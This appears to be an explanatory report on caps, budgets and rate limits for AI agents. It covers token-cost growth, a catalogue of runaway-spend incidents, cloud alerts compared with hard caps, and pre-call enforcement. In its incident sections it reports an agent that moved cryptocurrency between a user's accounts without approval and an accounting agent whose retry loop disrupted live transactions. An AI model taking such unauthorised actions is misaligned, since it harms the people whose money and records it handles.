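# Budgets, rate limits and resource caps for AI agents

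## What a cap on an agent consists of

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model receives a task and a list of tools, such as web search, a command line and a payment service. It chooses which tools to use and how often, until it gives a final answer or something stops it. A conventional program that sends out invoices makes about as many requests as there are invoices. An agent told to sort out the invoices may make six requests or six hundred, and its operator learns the number only afterwards. The agent may also start other agents to help or pay some of the bills.

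Operators and the companies that sell them models set numerical limits on agents, such as a maximum number of dollars per month, steps per task or requests per minute, or a maximum size for any payment. The industry uses the terms cap, budget, quota, rate limit, spend limit and alert loosely, and two limits with the same name and number can behave in opposite ways when an agent reaches them.

### The loop and its bill

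Bolin (2026), who works on OpenAI's programming agent Codex, describes how it runs in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. An ordinary program called the harness combines standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request into a prompt, and sends it to the model provider. The provider's software splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of one, and the model generates more tokens in reply. The reply is either a message to the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call, a short piece of structured text such as a request to run a command that prints a file. The model only generates text, so the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before control returns to the user. Every call that runs on the operator's side passes through the harness, which can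 therefore refuse it.

Providers charge separately for input and output tokens. In late 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists standard prices of $8 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Tools add to both kinds of tokens. The description of every available tool is input on every call, whether or not the model uses it (Anthropic's set of browser tools adds about 6,600 tokens). When the model calls a tool, its request is output and the result is input. Some tools also carry a fee. Both companies charge $10 per thousand web searches. OpenAI charges between $0.03 and $1.92 for twenty minutes of a container, the isolated machine in which an agent runs code, and Anthropic charges $0.08 for each hour that an agent session is active on its managed service.

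In Anthropic's worked example, a one-hour coding session that reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000 costs $0.58, more than half of it for output. Many agents in actual use read far more. *TokTier* (2026), a paper on serving agents, draws on about 154,000 calls from interactive coding sessions. The median call carried 86,000 tokens of context with Codex and 123,000 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Almost all of this was text the provider had already processed. In separate traces from autonomous agents, the median step added 857 tokens to 126,180 already processed.

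### Why cost outruns the number of steps

Let P be the length of the starting prompt and T the length of a tool result, both in tokens, and suppose that every result stays in the conversation. The first call reads P, the next one P + T, the one after that P + 2T, and call number N reads P + (N − 1)T. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, add these up, leaving aside the model's own replies, which also pile up. The total input over N calls is

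N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T

The P term grows in proportion to the number of calls. The T term grows with its square, because each call rereads all earlier results. With P = 2,000 and T = 1,500, a run of 40 calls reads 80,000 tokens of starting prompt and 1.17 million tokens of old results, for a total of 1.25 million. A run of 80 calls reads 4.9 million. At the Opus 5.5 input price, doubling the number of calls raises the cost from $5.00 to $19.60, nearly four times as much.

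The number of calls, N, is not fixed in advance. In the interactive traces in *TokTier*, one user request led to 3 to 5 model calls at the median and 87 to 103 at the 99th percentile. With the same P and T, 4 calls read 17,000 tokens and 100 calls read 7.6 million, so 25 times as many calls read about 450 times as many tokens.

Measured runs follow the formula, but which term dominates depends on the job. In *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026), a test in which an agent moves through street-level images to work out where it is, accumulated results dominated. The median input of Google's Gemini 3 Flash on one task rose from about 1,100 tokens at the first step to 32,600 at the 40th, and a median episode read 649,000 tokens. In *TokenCast* (2026), by contrast, an agent had to answer a question about long documents and save the answer in a file. It had the answer on its first call, but the write failed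 because the file already existed. Replacing the file and checking the work took five more calls, each of which reread about 130,000 tokens and wrote between 128 and 350. The run used 787,465 tokens, 99.7% of them input, and most of that use resulted from a trivial error.

Caching slows this growth. Providers keep the processed form of a prompt for a while, and when the next prompt opens with exactly the same text, they bill that part at a lower rate, which for Opus 5.5 is a twentieth of the input price. Bolin writes that with cache hits the cost of sampling the model is linear rather than quadratic. This holds for the computation but only partly for the bill, because providers still charge for cached tokens. If every call in the worked example hit the cache, input would cost about $0.54 for 40 calls and $1.56 for 80, nearly three times as much for twice as many calls. If the list of tools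 changes during a run, or the run pauses for longer than the cache's lifetime (five minutes in Anthropic's cheaper option), the next call loses the discount on the whole history.

The harness can also shorten the history. If it holds the context to a fixed length W, then n calls read n·W tokens, according to the derivation in *Agentic Context Management* (2026), so the total no longer grows with the square of n. Codex does something close to this through compaction, which replaces a conversation that passes a set length with a much shorter stand-in. Deleting old results also saves tokens, but agents can then fail tasks that depend on those results. When Zhang and colleagues reran 12 such tasks with models from two providers, the agents completed 2 after deletion and 10 or 11 after compression.

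Compaction keeps an agent's history short, which makes each step cheaper but also removes a built-in limit on how long the agent can run. Every model has a context window, the most tokens it can handle in one call, and a history that only grows will eventually exceed that or a similar limit. In *GeoGuesser Bench*, 93 episodes ended because the request had outgrown the provider's size limit, which nobody had chosen as a budget.

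### The four parts

A cap consists of a limit on a quantity, the scope and time window over which that quantity is counted, and what happens when the limit is exceeded. The number means little if any of these is left unstated.

The quantity being capped is the easiest part to get wrong, because two token limits may count different tokens. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a limit on input tokens per minute that by default excludes tokens read from the cache, although the customer still pays for them. With a limit of 2 million a minute and 80% of the input cached, an organisation can process 10 million input tokens a minute. At 98% cached, which is typical of a coding agent's median call, the same calculation gives 100 million. Such a limit protects the provider's machines but does little to limit the customer's bill.

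A cap's scope may be one call, one task, one agent, one user or a whole organisation. Scope matters most when one agent starts several others (fan-out). Twenty agents capped at $5 each can spend $100 in total without any of them exceeding its cap.

The window may be a minute, a calendar month or the life of a task. Spending can be uneven within it, so a cap of $500 a month lets an agent spend all $500 in the first hour.

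When an agent reaches a cap, the program enforcing it may refuse the next call, end the run, ask a person, send an email or do nothing. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes two controls that a customer can set to the same dollar amount. OpenAI sends a notice when spending reaches a spend alert but keeps serving requests, whereas it answers further requests with an error once spending reaches a hard spend limit.

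A budget is an amount of something allotted to some scope for some window of time. The term doesn't specify what happens when the amount runs out. A budget is a hard cap if something outside the model refuses the next call or action, an advisory budget if the model's instructions only state the number and ask the model to respect it, and an alert if the only consequence is a message to a person. A rate limit has a short window, and its capacity comes back automatically, by a method that differs between services. A quota is a ceiling, set by the supplier, on the total amount of a resource that an account may hold or use. Anthropic's monthly ceiling for each class of customer, $500 in the lowest standard class, is therefore a quota with a hard stop, although the company calls it a spend cap. The lower limit that a customer can set in the same console is the customer's own hard cap.

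| Limit | Quantity | Scope | Window | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly spend cap (Anthropic) | dollars | organisation | calendar month | requests fail until the next month or a raised cap |
| Input-token rate limit (Anthropic) | uncached input tokens, per model class | organisation, or a workspace within it | a minute, with capacity refilling continuously | requests fail until capacity returns |
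| Spend alert (OpenAI) | dollars | organisation or project | month | a notice goes out and traffic continues |
| Hard spend limit (OpenAI) | dollars | organisation or project | month | requests fail, after a short delay |

A program that reads only the error type can confuse one kind of cap with another. Anthropic returns the same error type for an exhausted rate limit and an exhausted monthly cap. An agent that waits and retries will get through if it hit the rate limit, but if it hit the monthly cap, it may keep failing until the first of the month.

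### What an agent consumes and what it commits

An agent uses up tokens, searches and container minutes while it works, and its actions tie up other resources. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether models can predict their own resource use, distinguishes an internal budget, the tokens that the model's reasoning takes, from an external budget, the money, time and inventory that its actions tie up. In one of its test environments, a simulated warehouse, an agent makes purchasing and allocation decisions for 24 weeks over only 12 turns. The run is short, but the orders may be large. Dollars, weeks and storage space each have a separate limit, so an order can fit the cash limit but exceed the storage limit.

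An agent consumes tokens and compute, and it makes commitments such as payments, messages and deletions. The amount it consumes doesn't determine the size of its commitments. A tool call that transfers $50,000 uses about as many tokens as one that transfers $5, so a $2 cap on model use allows both. An agent can also read a million tokens of documents and change nothing. The provider already meters most consumption in dollars. Commitments need a separate count for each kind of action, and for some, such as emails to strangers or deleted records, there may be no count unless the operator builds one. The operator pays for wasted tokens, but the loss from a deleted record also falls on the person whose record it was, who may have had no part in setting the limit.

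Some costs are hard to classify. A rented server is compute, but if the agent starts one and leaves it running, the charges continue after the loop has ended, much as they would under a signed contract.

### A step limit and a prepaid balance

The most common cap on an agent limits its turns rather than its spending. In Anthropic's software kit for building agents, the operator can set a maximum number of turns, where a turn is one reply from the model. The documentation describes an agent that repairs a failing test suite in four turns, three with tool calls and a final one to report. A maximum of two turns would have stopped it before it edited any code, and a maximum of three would have allowed the repair but cut off the report. In OpenAI's kit, exceeding the maximum raises an error that the operator's own code has to handle.

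This cap has all four parts. The quantity is model turns, the scope is one run, the window is the life of that run, and on breach the run ends. It is a hard cap because the harness enforces it. It is a poor proxy for a budget, since it bounds N but not T. By Anthropic's estimate, a 500-kilobyte research paper comes to about 125,000 tokens. An agent that fetches one at the start of a 40-call run and keeps it in the conversation rereads it on each of the 39 later calls. That adds 4.9 million input tokens but uses no more turns than a 1,500-token result would. The limit also doesn't bound actions. According to the documentation of TanStack's *maxIterations*, the equivalent setting in an open-source programming library, one turn can contain many parallel tool calls, so a limit of ten turns could cover ten messages or several hundred. A step limit does reliably end a loop that is making no progress,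 and the Anthropic kit offers a separate limit in dollars.

A prepaid balance can act as a hard cap on spending. New customers of OpenAI's API buy credit in advance, for as little as $5, and according to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*, requests begin to fail once the credit is gone. The quantity is dollars, the scope is the organisation, and the only window is the year after which credit expires. OpenAI enforces the cap on its own servers, out of the agent's reach. Access may not stop at once, so OpenAI tells customers not to treat the balance as an instantaneous cutoff. Any usage in the interval shows up as a negative balance, which OpenAI deducts from the next purchase. The amount spent past a cap before enforcement takes effect is its overshoot, and even a hard cap can have one. Automatic top-up is on by default when a customer sets up the account. With it on, a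 low balance triggers another purchase, so the balance may not limit spending as the customer expected.

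## How agent runs overspend: the recorded incidents

The best-documented cases of agents overspending come from issue trackers on GitHub, the public lists where open-source projects record bugs and requests. Users sometimes complain there about surprising bills. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed incidents and 47 supplementary entries from a search of 21 projects' trackers. Security reports and company blogs cite much larger sums, most of them with less evidence.

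### Khan's catalogue

Most of the 21 projects are frameworks, libraries that supply a ready-made harness. Khan started from projects with agent-related tags and at least 1,000 GitHub stars, and kept those that had either a setting for cost or token limits or an issue whose title mentioned runaway spending. Khan then searched their issue trackers for terms such as "runaway", "infinite loop" and "token limit", found 167 candidate issues, and kept 110. An issue qualified if it reported a loss or a growth in tokens, if it described a specific mechanism, or if the project's maintainers acknowledged the problem in it.

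In each of the 63 confirmed incidents, a user reported an overrun with reproducible symptoms. In another 28 entries, a maintainer admitted that a budget feature was missing or broken. A further 14 entries are requests for such a feature, and 5 are borderline. In at least one entry, the problem was the opposite of overspending. An example in the documentation of Pydantic AI, a Python framework, failed because it hit its own default token limit.

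A second rater, who had not seen the original labels, sorted the entries into four types: bugs since fixed, bugs still open, statements by maintainers, and feature requests. The two raters agreed on 101 of 113 ratings, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.837, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. They agreed least on feature requests, because a question about how to control spending can be either a request or a complaint. The kappa doesn't apply to the number 63, however. The four labels mark 82 entries as bugs, and Khan describes the split into 63 and 47 as a separate editorial grouping that readers can't reproduce by filtering the published file on one column.

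### The mechanisms

Khan also sorted all 110 entries, including feature requests and maintainers' admissions, by what drove up the cost.

| Mechanism | Entries | Frameworks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Costs the user could not see | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 |
| Growing storage | 13 | 5 |
| No budget feature | 12 | 6 |
| Fan-out | 11 | 6 |
| Provider settings silently dropped | 6 | 3 |
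| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

A retry loop usually starts when a tool call fails. The model receives the error message and tries again because its task is unfinished. If the agent can't fix the cause, such as a service rejecting its password, the next attempt fails in the same way. Each attempt may cost only a few cents, but the loop can continue indefinitely unless the harness limits the number of failures or the amount spent.

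A loop can also arise without a failing tool. Both Claude Code entries in the catalogue involve repeated compaction of the history. One user spent $235 in four days this way. Anthropic fixed that bug within two days of the report, but users filed at least ten more reports of the same pattern between August and December 2025.

Costs that users can't see let an overrun continue, though they don't cause it. A harness gets the cost of a call from a usage figure that the provider returns with the reply. When the provider streams the reply, this figure comes at the end, so a harness that cancels midway may never receive it. Khan also cites reports from the Pydantic AI project of providers returning incomplete figures. In either case the running total is too low, so a cap that relies on it lets the agent spend more than the operator intended.

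Khan found that context grew at three points. DSPy, a tool that builds and tunes prompts automatically, put training data into the prompts before the agent ran, which led to a 70% overshoot in one case. Mastra, a TypeScript framework, had a token limiter that did not run on every pass through the loop, so the history could grow between checks. Mastra's monitoring also used a model to observe the agent, and one observation could take up to 2 million tokens, which would cost $8 at the Opus 5.5 input price. The maintainers of smolagents, a Python framework, decided against shortening old steps because doing so could introduce errors that nobody would notice. That worry is reasonable, since Zhang and colleagues saw failures after deleting old results.

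Storage can grow by the same formula as the rereading if a framework saves a full copy of the conversation after every step. The 40-call run in the earlier worked example ends with a conversation of about 60,000 tokens, but its saved copies would total 1.25 million. A limit on tokens sent to the model would not count these copies.

The 12 entries under "no budget feature" cover frameworks that had no limit on total spending, had one that silently stopped working, or left developers to write the enforcement code themselves. Some users relied on a step limit instead, which does not cap the size of each call.

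Fan-out can cause an overrun even when every agent checks a shared budget. Suppose $10 remains and an agent starts five others, each about to make a call that costs $3. All five check the balance, find $10 and go ahead. None of them records its spending until its call returns, so together they spend $15. Programmers call this a race condition, and it happens because of the gap between checking the balance and updating it. A lock on the balance closes the gap if the program sets aside the estimated cost while it holds the lock. Khan proposes a budget type in the programming language Rust that makes the faulty version fail to compile. Khan justifies it by calling this race the most common failure in the catalogue, but the catalogue has 27 entries for retry loops and only 11 for fan-out.

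The two smallest groups have 6 entries each. In one, the framework accepts a setting from the developer but never passes it to the provider, so the developer believes a restriction is in force when it isn't. In the other, images or other media inflate the prompt. One image, which the framework had encoded as a long string of text, overflowed the context 31 times over.

The two raters agreed only moderately on these mechanisms, with a kappa of 0.44. Agreement was higher for hidden costs (0.78) and media (0.65), but the other categories overlap. For instance, a retry loop lengthens the context, so a rater could file the same issue under either heading. Khan calls the eight-way division exploratory. Another pair of raters might reorder the middle rows of the table, so small differences, such as 13 against 11, mean little.

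### The limits of the catalogue

The catalogue does not show how often agents overspend, and Khan does not claim that it does. Khan chose projects partly because their users had complained about cost, then searched those projects for more of these complaints. The catalogue omits closed products such as Cursor and Replit, and incidents that companies recorded only in private. Its dates are also hard to reconcile, because the two search rounds, in summer and autumn 2025, supplied 109 entries, yet Khan dates 15 entries to the first months of 2026.

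To test whether the search method had biased the result, Khan read 186 of the 3,461 issues in 20 other projects, chosen only by their star counts. Twelve of the 20 had at least one qualifying report, and the main mechanisms appeared again. This is the best evidence that the mechanisms are common to agent software and not limited to a few badly built projects. It is still weak, because one person did all the coding and had read the full discussion for only about 25 of the 63 qualifying reports (the match with the number of confirmed incidents is a coincidence). The finding that 60% of projects had a report also doesn't measure the share of runs affected, because a project with one complaint in a million runs counts as much as one that fails every day.

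Khan notes that no one prevented any of these overruns before a user had paid for them. An issue tracker is unlikely to contain a prevented overrun, because a user whose cap worked has nothing to report.

The recorded losses are modest. The largest, about $2,150 reported by one user, dominates the catalogue's total, and many entries give no dollar figure. The recorded amounts may be small because many GitHub users are individuals, and a company with a large loss has reasons to stay quiet.

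### The $50,000 ledger

A more expensive case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by the Google-owned security firm Mandiant that draws on its field observations. According to Help Net Security's summary, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), an accounting agent entered a runaway loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls (requests to another company's service) in less than an hour. It ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

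*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) attributes further details to the same report. A global financial-services company had assigned the agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger. The agent encountered a corrupted null value, a marker for missing data, and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. It then tried repeatedly to correct the entry. If this account is right, the incident is of the most common type in Khan's catalogue and cost more than twenty times the largest loss there.

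The figures work out at about $3.30 a call and more than four calls a second. At the Opus 5.5 input price, $3.30 buys over 800,000 uncached tokens, nearly seven times as many as the median Claude Code call contained in the *TokTier* traces. A single loop that waits for each reply could hardly make four such calls a second. The agent probably ran many calls in parallel, or the bill included paid services other than the model. The difference matters for prevention, because a token cap would not have counted fees for other services.

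Churchill, whose company runs its own agents, argues that a cumulative budget and a cap on the call rate, both checked before each paid action, would have stopped the agent within a few hundred calls. These limits could plausibly have contained the bill, but they might not have prevented the disrupted transactions, because by Churchill's account the agent could write directly to the billing databases. A single wrong entry uses almost no tokens, so a spending cap could have reduced the number of bad writes but not prevented the early ones.

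This is the best-supported of the large sums because it comes from a named and experienced source. But Mandiant does not identify the company, and outsiders cannot check the arithmetic without an invoice or a log.

### Sums with little behind them

The story that four agents spent $47,000 in 11 days has weaker support. Carpenter (2026), in *How an AI Agent Ran Up a $47,000 Bill in 11 Days*, dates it to November 2025 and blames an infinite retry loop that a team with logging and monitoring failed to notice. The post names no team, provider or witness and links to no first-hand account. It also gives the daily cost as $4,700, although $47,000 over 11 days is about $4,270 a day. The rest of the post describes a budget tool that Carpenter's company sells. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) also gives the $47,000 figure without a source, in a claim that budgets and rate caps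 could turn a $47,000 incident into a $200 one. The story could be true, but the second mention adds no evidence, and the support is too weak to use the figure to estimate a typical loss.

SatGate, which sells spending controls, calculated the losses in its *AI Agent Runaway Spend Index* (2026) from five assumed scenarios, and labels them as modelled. The index gives a largest loss of $134,400 and a median of $1,840, but $1,840 is the smallest of the five figures, and their median is $9,600. The word "index" could mislead readers into thinking that the losses, and the savings of over 90% that SatGate gives for every scenario, come from a survey of real bills.

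Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the data-security company Cyera, collected 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group them, and then reviewed the results by hand. In 188 cases, an AI system had damaged a company's live systems with no attacker involved. They classify 19 of these as financial harm in their text but 10 in their chart, and the category includes trading losses as well as runaway bills. Deletion of data or code is far more common, with 65 cases in the text and 69 in the chart. This suggests that a spending limit addresses only a small part of the reported damage. They acknowledge that their collection leans towards dramatic incidents, so it may underrepresent large bills relative to deleted databases.

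In one recorded incident, a user told Claude Code to close a single cryptocurrency position. According to the user's report, the agent moved about 1,446 USDT (a digital currency pegged to the dollar) into another of the user's trading accounts without approval. The transfer involved no unusual consumption, so no practical cap on model use would have stopped it.

Theft can also cause large AI bills. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), a thief who supplied stolen keys to a reselling service made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million. That comes to about $2 a call, so the $3.30 in the ledger case is high but plausible. A retry limit in the company's harness would stop a runaway loop but not a thief, who sends requests straight to the provider with the company's key.

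### Causes and frequency

The reports are better evidence of what causes overruns than of how often they happen, because a single well-described report can establish how an overrun happened. Fan-out can result from only two lines of code in the wrong order. A retry loop requires a tool that fails and a harness that doesn't count attempts. Khan's second group of projects shows that developers working independently make the same mistakes. The reports can't establish which of these causes wastes the most money overall, because the counts for each mechanism measure complaints and most entries don't include a reliable loss figure.

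Estimating how often agents overspend would require a count of all agent runs, including those that finished within budget. Providers and operators have that information, but none of these sources reports it. Incident counts over time can't substitute for it. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a jump from December, which they attribute to the arrival of autonomous coding tools in companies. Khan lists 25 entries from 2024 and 52 from 2025, but does not treat this as acceleration because the number of frameworks and the activity on GitHub grew over the same period. Khan's caution is the better reading of both sets of numbers, because if ten times as many people run agents, ten times as many will complain, even if each run is as safe as before.

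## Budgets that warn and budgets that stop

Companies faced runaway computing bills before anyone ran a language model in a loop. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft rent out servers, storage and software and charge by usage. They have long let customers set budgets, but in most cases a budget only sent an email, so a customer with a $100 budget could still run up a $10,000 bill.

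### What a cloud budget does

Google now labels a budget that only sends warnings "alerts only". According to Google Cloud's *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts*, the customer enters an amount for a period, and by default Google emails the customer's billing staff when recorded costs reach 50%, 90% and 100% of it. Google can also send an alert when it forecasts that the month's costs will pass a threshold. The customer's services keep running after these alerts. InfoQ (2023) described the budget features of AWS and Microsoft as similar.

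The email also arrives late, because a provider has to count the usage, price it, apply discounts and add the result to the customer's account before a budget can register it. AWS updates its budgets up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that costs may pass the threshold before the notice goes out. Google keeps tracking a monthly budget for the first two days of the next month to catch late costs. Snowflake, a data-storage company, calls this gap the budget refresh interval. It lets customers shorten the interval to one hour, though this raises the computing cost of the budget itself (*Cost management — Updating budgets more frequently*, 2025).

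Customers can easily mistake a budget that only sends alerts for a limit. In *Charges exceed budget notifications by multiples*, a question on AWS's community site re:Post, someone studying for an AWS certificate had set a budget "in order to prevent charges". The first alert came when the bill was already several times the budget. The reply quoted AWS's warning that alerts can be delayed.

### Why providers did not simply cut customers off

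Customers who wanted a budget to stop spending could set that up themselves. AWS added budget actions in October 2020, according to AWS's *Document history*. These can, for example, block an account from creating new resources, though this doesn't switch off servers already running. Google lets a budget send messages to a customer's own program, which can then disconnect a project (a group of resources that Google bills together) from its billing account.

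Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications* warns that this cut-off ends every service in the project, including the free ones, and still doesn't guarantee that the customer stays within budget, because the notification arrives late. The page's sample Python program starts in simulation mode, so if a customer installs it unchanged, it logs "Billing disabled. (Simulated)" while the charges continue.

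Data loss is one reason for caution with budgets that stop all spending. Stored data costs money for as long as it exists, so the only way to end that cost is to delete the data. Google Cloud's *Control resource usage with notifications* warns that once a customer disables billing, all of the project's resources are eventually lost. It also describes a milder option, in which a research project shuts down its virtual machines but keeps its results in storage, so charges fall but don't stop.

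A budget that stops spending can also break a service. A company whose website runs on a cloud provider loses customers if the provider switches it off, so a cap is harder to justify for a service with paying users. When Google introduced budget messages, it named students, researchers and developers working in test environments as people who might want a cap, according to eWeek's *Google Cloud Budget Notification Feature Helps Customers Limit Costs*.

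Billing data can also be wrong. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026) reports a 2025 Google billing bug that billed some developers more than $70,000 for services they had never used. A cap based on those figures would have shut down customers who owed nothing.

### The cost of a delay

With an alert, the overshoot depends on how fast the money is going and how long it takes anyone to act:

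overshoot = spending rate × delay before someone acts

The delay includes the time the provider takes to record the cost and send the notice, and the time a person takes to read it and shut something down. The formula doesn't include the size of the budget. A lower budget starts the delay earlier but doesn't shorten it.

In February 2026, a thief used an API key stolen from a three-person software company in Mexico to generate images and text with Google's Gemini models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. An API key is a string of characters that identifies the paying customer. The company normally spent about $180 a month, but the thief ran up $82,314.44 in 48 hours, or about $1,715 an hour. The figures come from a developer's post on Reddit, and Google has not published its own account.

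The table applies several delays to the company's normal rate, about $0.25 an hour, and to the thief's.

| Delay before someone acts | Overshoot at the normal rate | Overshoot at the thief's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $0.04 | $286 |
| 1 hour | $0.25 | $1,715 |
| 12 hours | $3 | $20,600 |
| 24 hours | $6 | $41,200 |

At the normal rate of spending, reading an alert email half a day late adds about the price of a cup of coffee to the bill. Alerts suit customers whose spending rises slowly over weeks. The thief would have passed a $200 monthly budget in seven minutes, and would have spent about $20,600 more by the time someone read the alert 12 hours later. The true figure could be higher or lower, because this estimate uses the 48-hour average and the rate of spending varied.

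Google advises customers with limited funds to set the budget below what they can afford. This works only if the expected overshoot is smaller than those funds. With a 12-hour delay, the Mexican company would have overshot by about $20,600, so even a budget of zero would not have kept its loss under $10,000.

A Google representative told the company that customers are responsible for securing their own keys, and Google had offered no reduction when Maruccia reported the case in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*. How the thief got the key is in dispute. Some Reddit users blamed a change in Google's rules on which keys customers had to keep secret, and the developers denied knowingly exposing theirs. According to Tom's Hardware, developers could at the time limit requests per minute or day, or ask for an alert at a dollar amount. A tight request limit would have slowed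 the spending, but neither control would have stopped it at a chosen amount.

Key theft is one form of denial of wallet, an attack that harms its victim by running up a metered bill. The theft can go unnoticed for far longer than a night. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that attackers used a key stolen from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to consume $600,000 of credits, and that nobody noticed for weeks. The spending rate may not have been unusual, since $600,000 over two weeks would be about $1,790 an hour. METR wasn't paying for the tokens, which may have given it less reason to watch the total.

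### Caps that stop

In 2026 providers began to offer budgets that stop usage instead of only sending a warning. On 16 March, about a month after the theft in Mexico, Google let developers set monthly dollar caps on Gemini projects in AI Studio, its tool for building with the models. In July it extended caps to its general cloud billing as a preview. In the announcement, *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, Google product manager Nambi (2026) promises that caps on AI services trigger within minutes of spending reaching the threshold.

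Google gains that speed by acting on an estimate. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that the caps use list prices and ignore discounts and credits, while actual costs usually appear within a day but sometimes take longer. A customer with a large discount may therefore hit the cap before their actual bill reaches that amount. Google still lets requests already under way finish and bills any spending over the cap. At the thief's rate, a ten-minute delay would have cost $286. The accounting agent in Mandiant's report spent more than $800 a minute, so a five-minute delay would have let through over $4,000.

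The caps cover the Gemini API, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI), and two services that run customers' code on request, Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions. Google can stop new spending on all four by refusing the next request, without deleting anything. The old worry about lost data therefore hardly applies, which is probably why services like these got caps first. Google doesn't yet offer caps on storage or rented virtual machines, and a cap on an eligible service doesn't stop the fixed charges for resources that persist.

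Each cap applies to one service in one project for one calendar month. A company with ten projects that caps all four services at $500 in each has authorized a total of $20,000 a month. Google lifts every cap automatically at the start of the next month, so a loop or a thief stopped on the 30th can resume on the 1st unless someone has fixed the cause. If an administrator lifts a cap by hand, even for one urgent job, it won't trigger again that month unless the administrator also raises the amount.

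AWS followed in September. New customers on a paid plan set a monthly limit of at least $20 for each project, according to Help Net Security's *AWS's new sign-up gives accounts spend caps, email invites, and agent-set permissions* (2026). When a project reaches its limit, AWS pauses it and stops its resources. AWS designed these limits for experiments, learning and test environments, and recommends them for live services only where a brief pause is acceptable. In early October, the feature was still available to only a limited number of customers.

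Companies that run AI models on Bedrock, an AWS service, have had to assemble their own spending controls. *Governing Amazon Bedrock costs*, an AWS re:Post guide to using Claude Code on Bedrock, recommends pairing each team's budget with a small program that ends the team's access once the budget is spent. The guide calls this a hard limit, but the program may act half a day late if it waits for AWS Budgets to register the overrun. AWS (2026) extended its automatic alerts for unusual spending to other companies' models on Bedrock, such as Claude, only on 19 August. Goldstuck reports in *AWS re:Invent* that in December AWS announced Bedrock Gateway, which gives each user, group or application a dollar budget and checks it before a request reaches the model. The administrator still chooses whether reaching the budget sends an alert or blocks further spending.

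### A balance that refilled itself

A prepaid balance can fail to cap spending, even without a billing delay, if it refills automatically. *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent* (Lichtenberg, August 2026) describes a weekend that Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, spent building a project with Claude. Jenkins had set his token balance to buy another $1,000 whenever it ran out. At dinner he checked his usage dashboard and found that the weekend had cost him $1,000.

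The $1,000 setting fixed the size of each purchase but didn't limit how many could be made. In effect it neither capped spending nor alerted Jenkins, who learned of the charge only because he happened to look. Many of his employees had limits and needed approval to exceed them, but he had exempted himself.

If the refill had been turned off, the session would have stopped, and Jenkins could have decided within a minute whether to buy more because he had his phone in hand. An alert would probably have worked too, for the same reason. But if he had gone to bed with the agent still running, he wouldn't have seen an alert until morning, and the refills could have continued until the agent finished or the card was declined.

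### When a warning is the better choice

A stop can cost more than the bill it prevents. Let r be the spending rate, d the delay before a person would respond to an alert, and q the probability that the spending is waste rather than useful work. A stop saves r × d if the spending is waste. It also interrupts the service, at a cost C, whether the spending is waste or not. Stopping is the better policy when

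q × r × d > C

Suppose an online shop takes $5,000 an hour in sales, and a busy day pushes its cloud costs over budget by $50 an hour. If the owner takes 12 hours to read the alert, an automatic stop would have saved at most $600. A one-hour outage would lose $5,000 in sales, and Google says that services may take up to an hour to recover after someone lifts a cap. The shop should choose the alert even if it is sure that the extra spending is waste.

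A coding agent working overnight at the same $50 an hour could also waste $600. If stopping it only delays the team's work, at a cost of $100, stopping is better whenever the chance of wasting the $600 is above one in six. Stopping may cost more if the agent leaves work half finished, but a person can usually restart it the next day.

The case for alerts is weaker with unattended agents, because they can spend much faster than ordinary software and often run when nobody is reading email. If the shop's AI key were stolen and used at $1,715 an hour, a 12-hour delay would cost $20,600. Stopping the whole shop for an hour would then be worthwhile if the chance of theft were above about one in four. Capping only the AI service would be better still, because the shop could keep selling. Keeping an agent in a separate project lowers the cost of a mistaken stop in the same way.

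An agent that answers customers' questions is harder to cap, because stopping it shuts down a service people are using. Its operator might reasonably prefer an alert to a hard stop, but only if someone is on duty to act on it. Otherwise the alert could go unanswered for a whole weekend.

Software developer Simon Willison argues in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* (2026) that budgets should stop spending by default, and that customers should have to tick a clearly worded box before a provider lets them exceed their limit. He expects most businesses and individuals to prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. He offers no survey to support this, and a shop with $5,000 an hour in sales might disagree. But such a business probably has someone who reads the settings and can tick the box, whereas a student with a practice account may not know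 that the budget only sends an email.

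## Enforcing a cap before the money is spent

A program that enforces a hard cap has to allow or refuse each model call before anyone knows what it will cost. Hotels handle the same problem by placing a hold on the guest's card at check-in for more than the stay should cost, then charging the real amount at checkout and releasing the rest. A harness can do the same with its budget for each call.

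### Reserve and settle

The program keeps a balance, which starts at the level of the cap. For each call it goes through five steps:

1. Estimate the most that the call could cost.
2. Refuse the call if the estimate is larger than the balance.
3. Otherwise subtract the estimate from the balance (the reservation).
4. Make the call.
5. Read the actual cost from the provider's reply and return the difference to the balance (the settlement).

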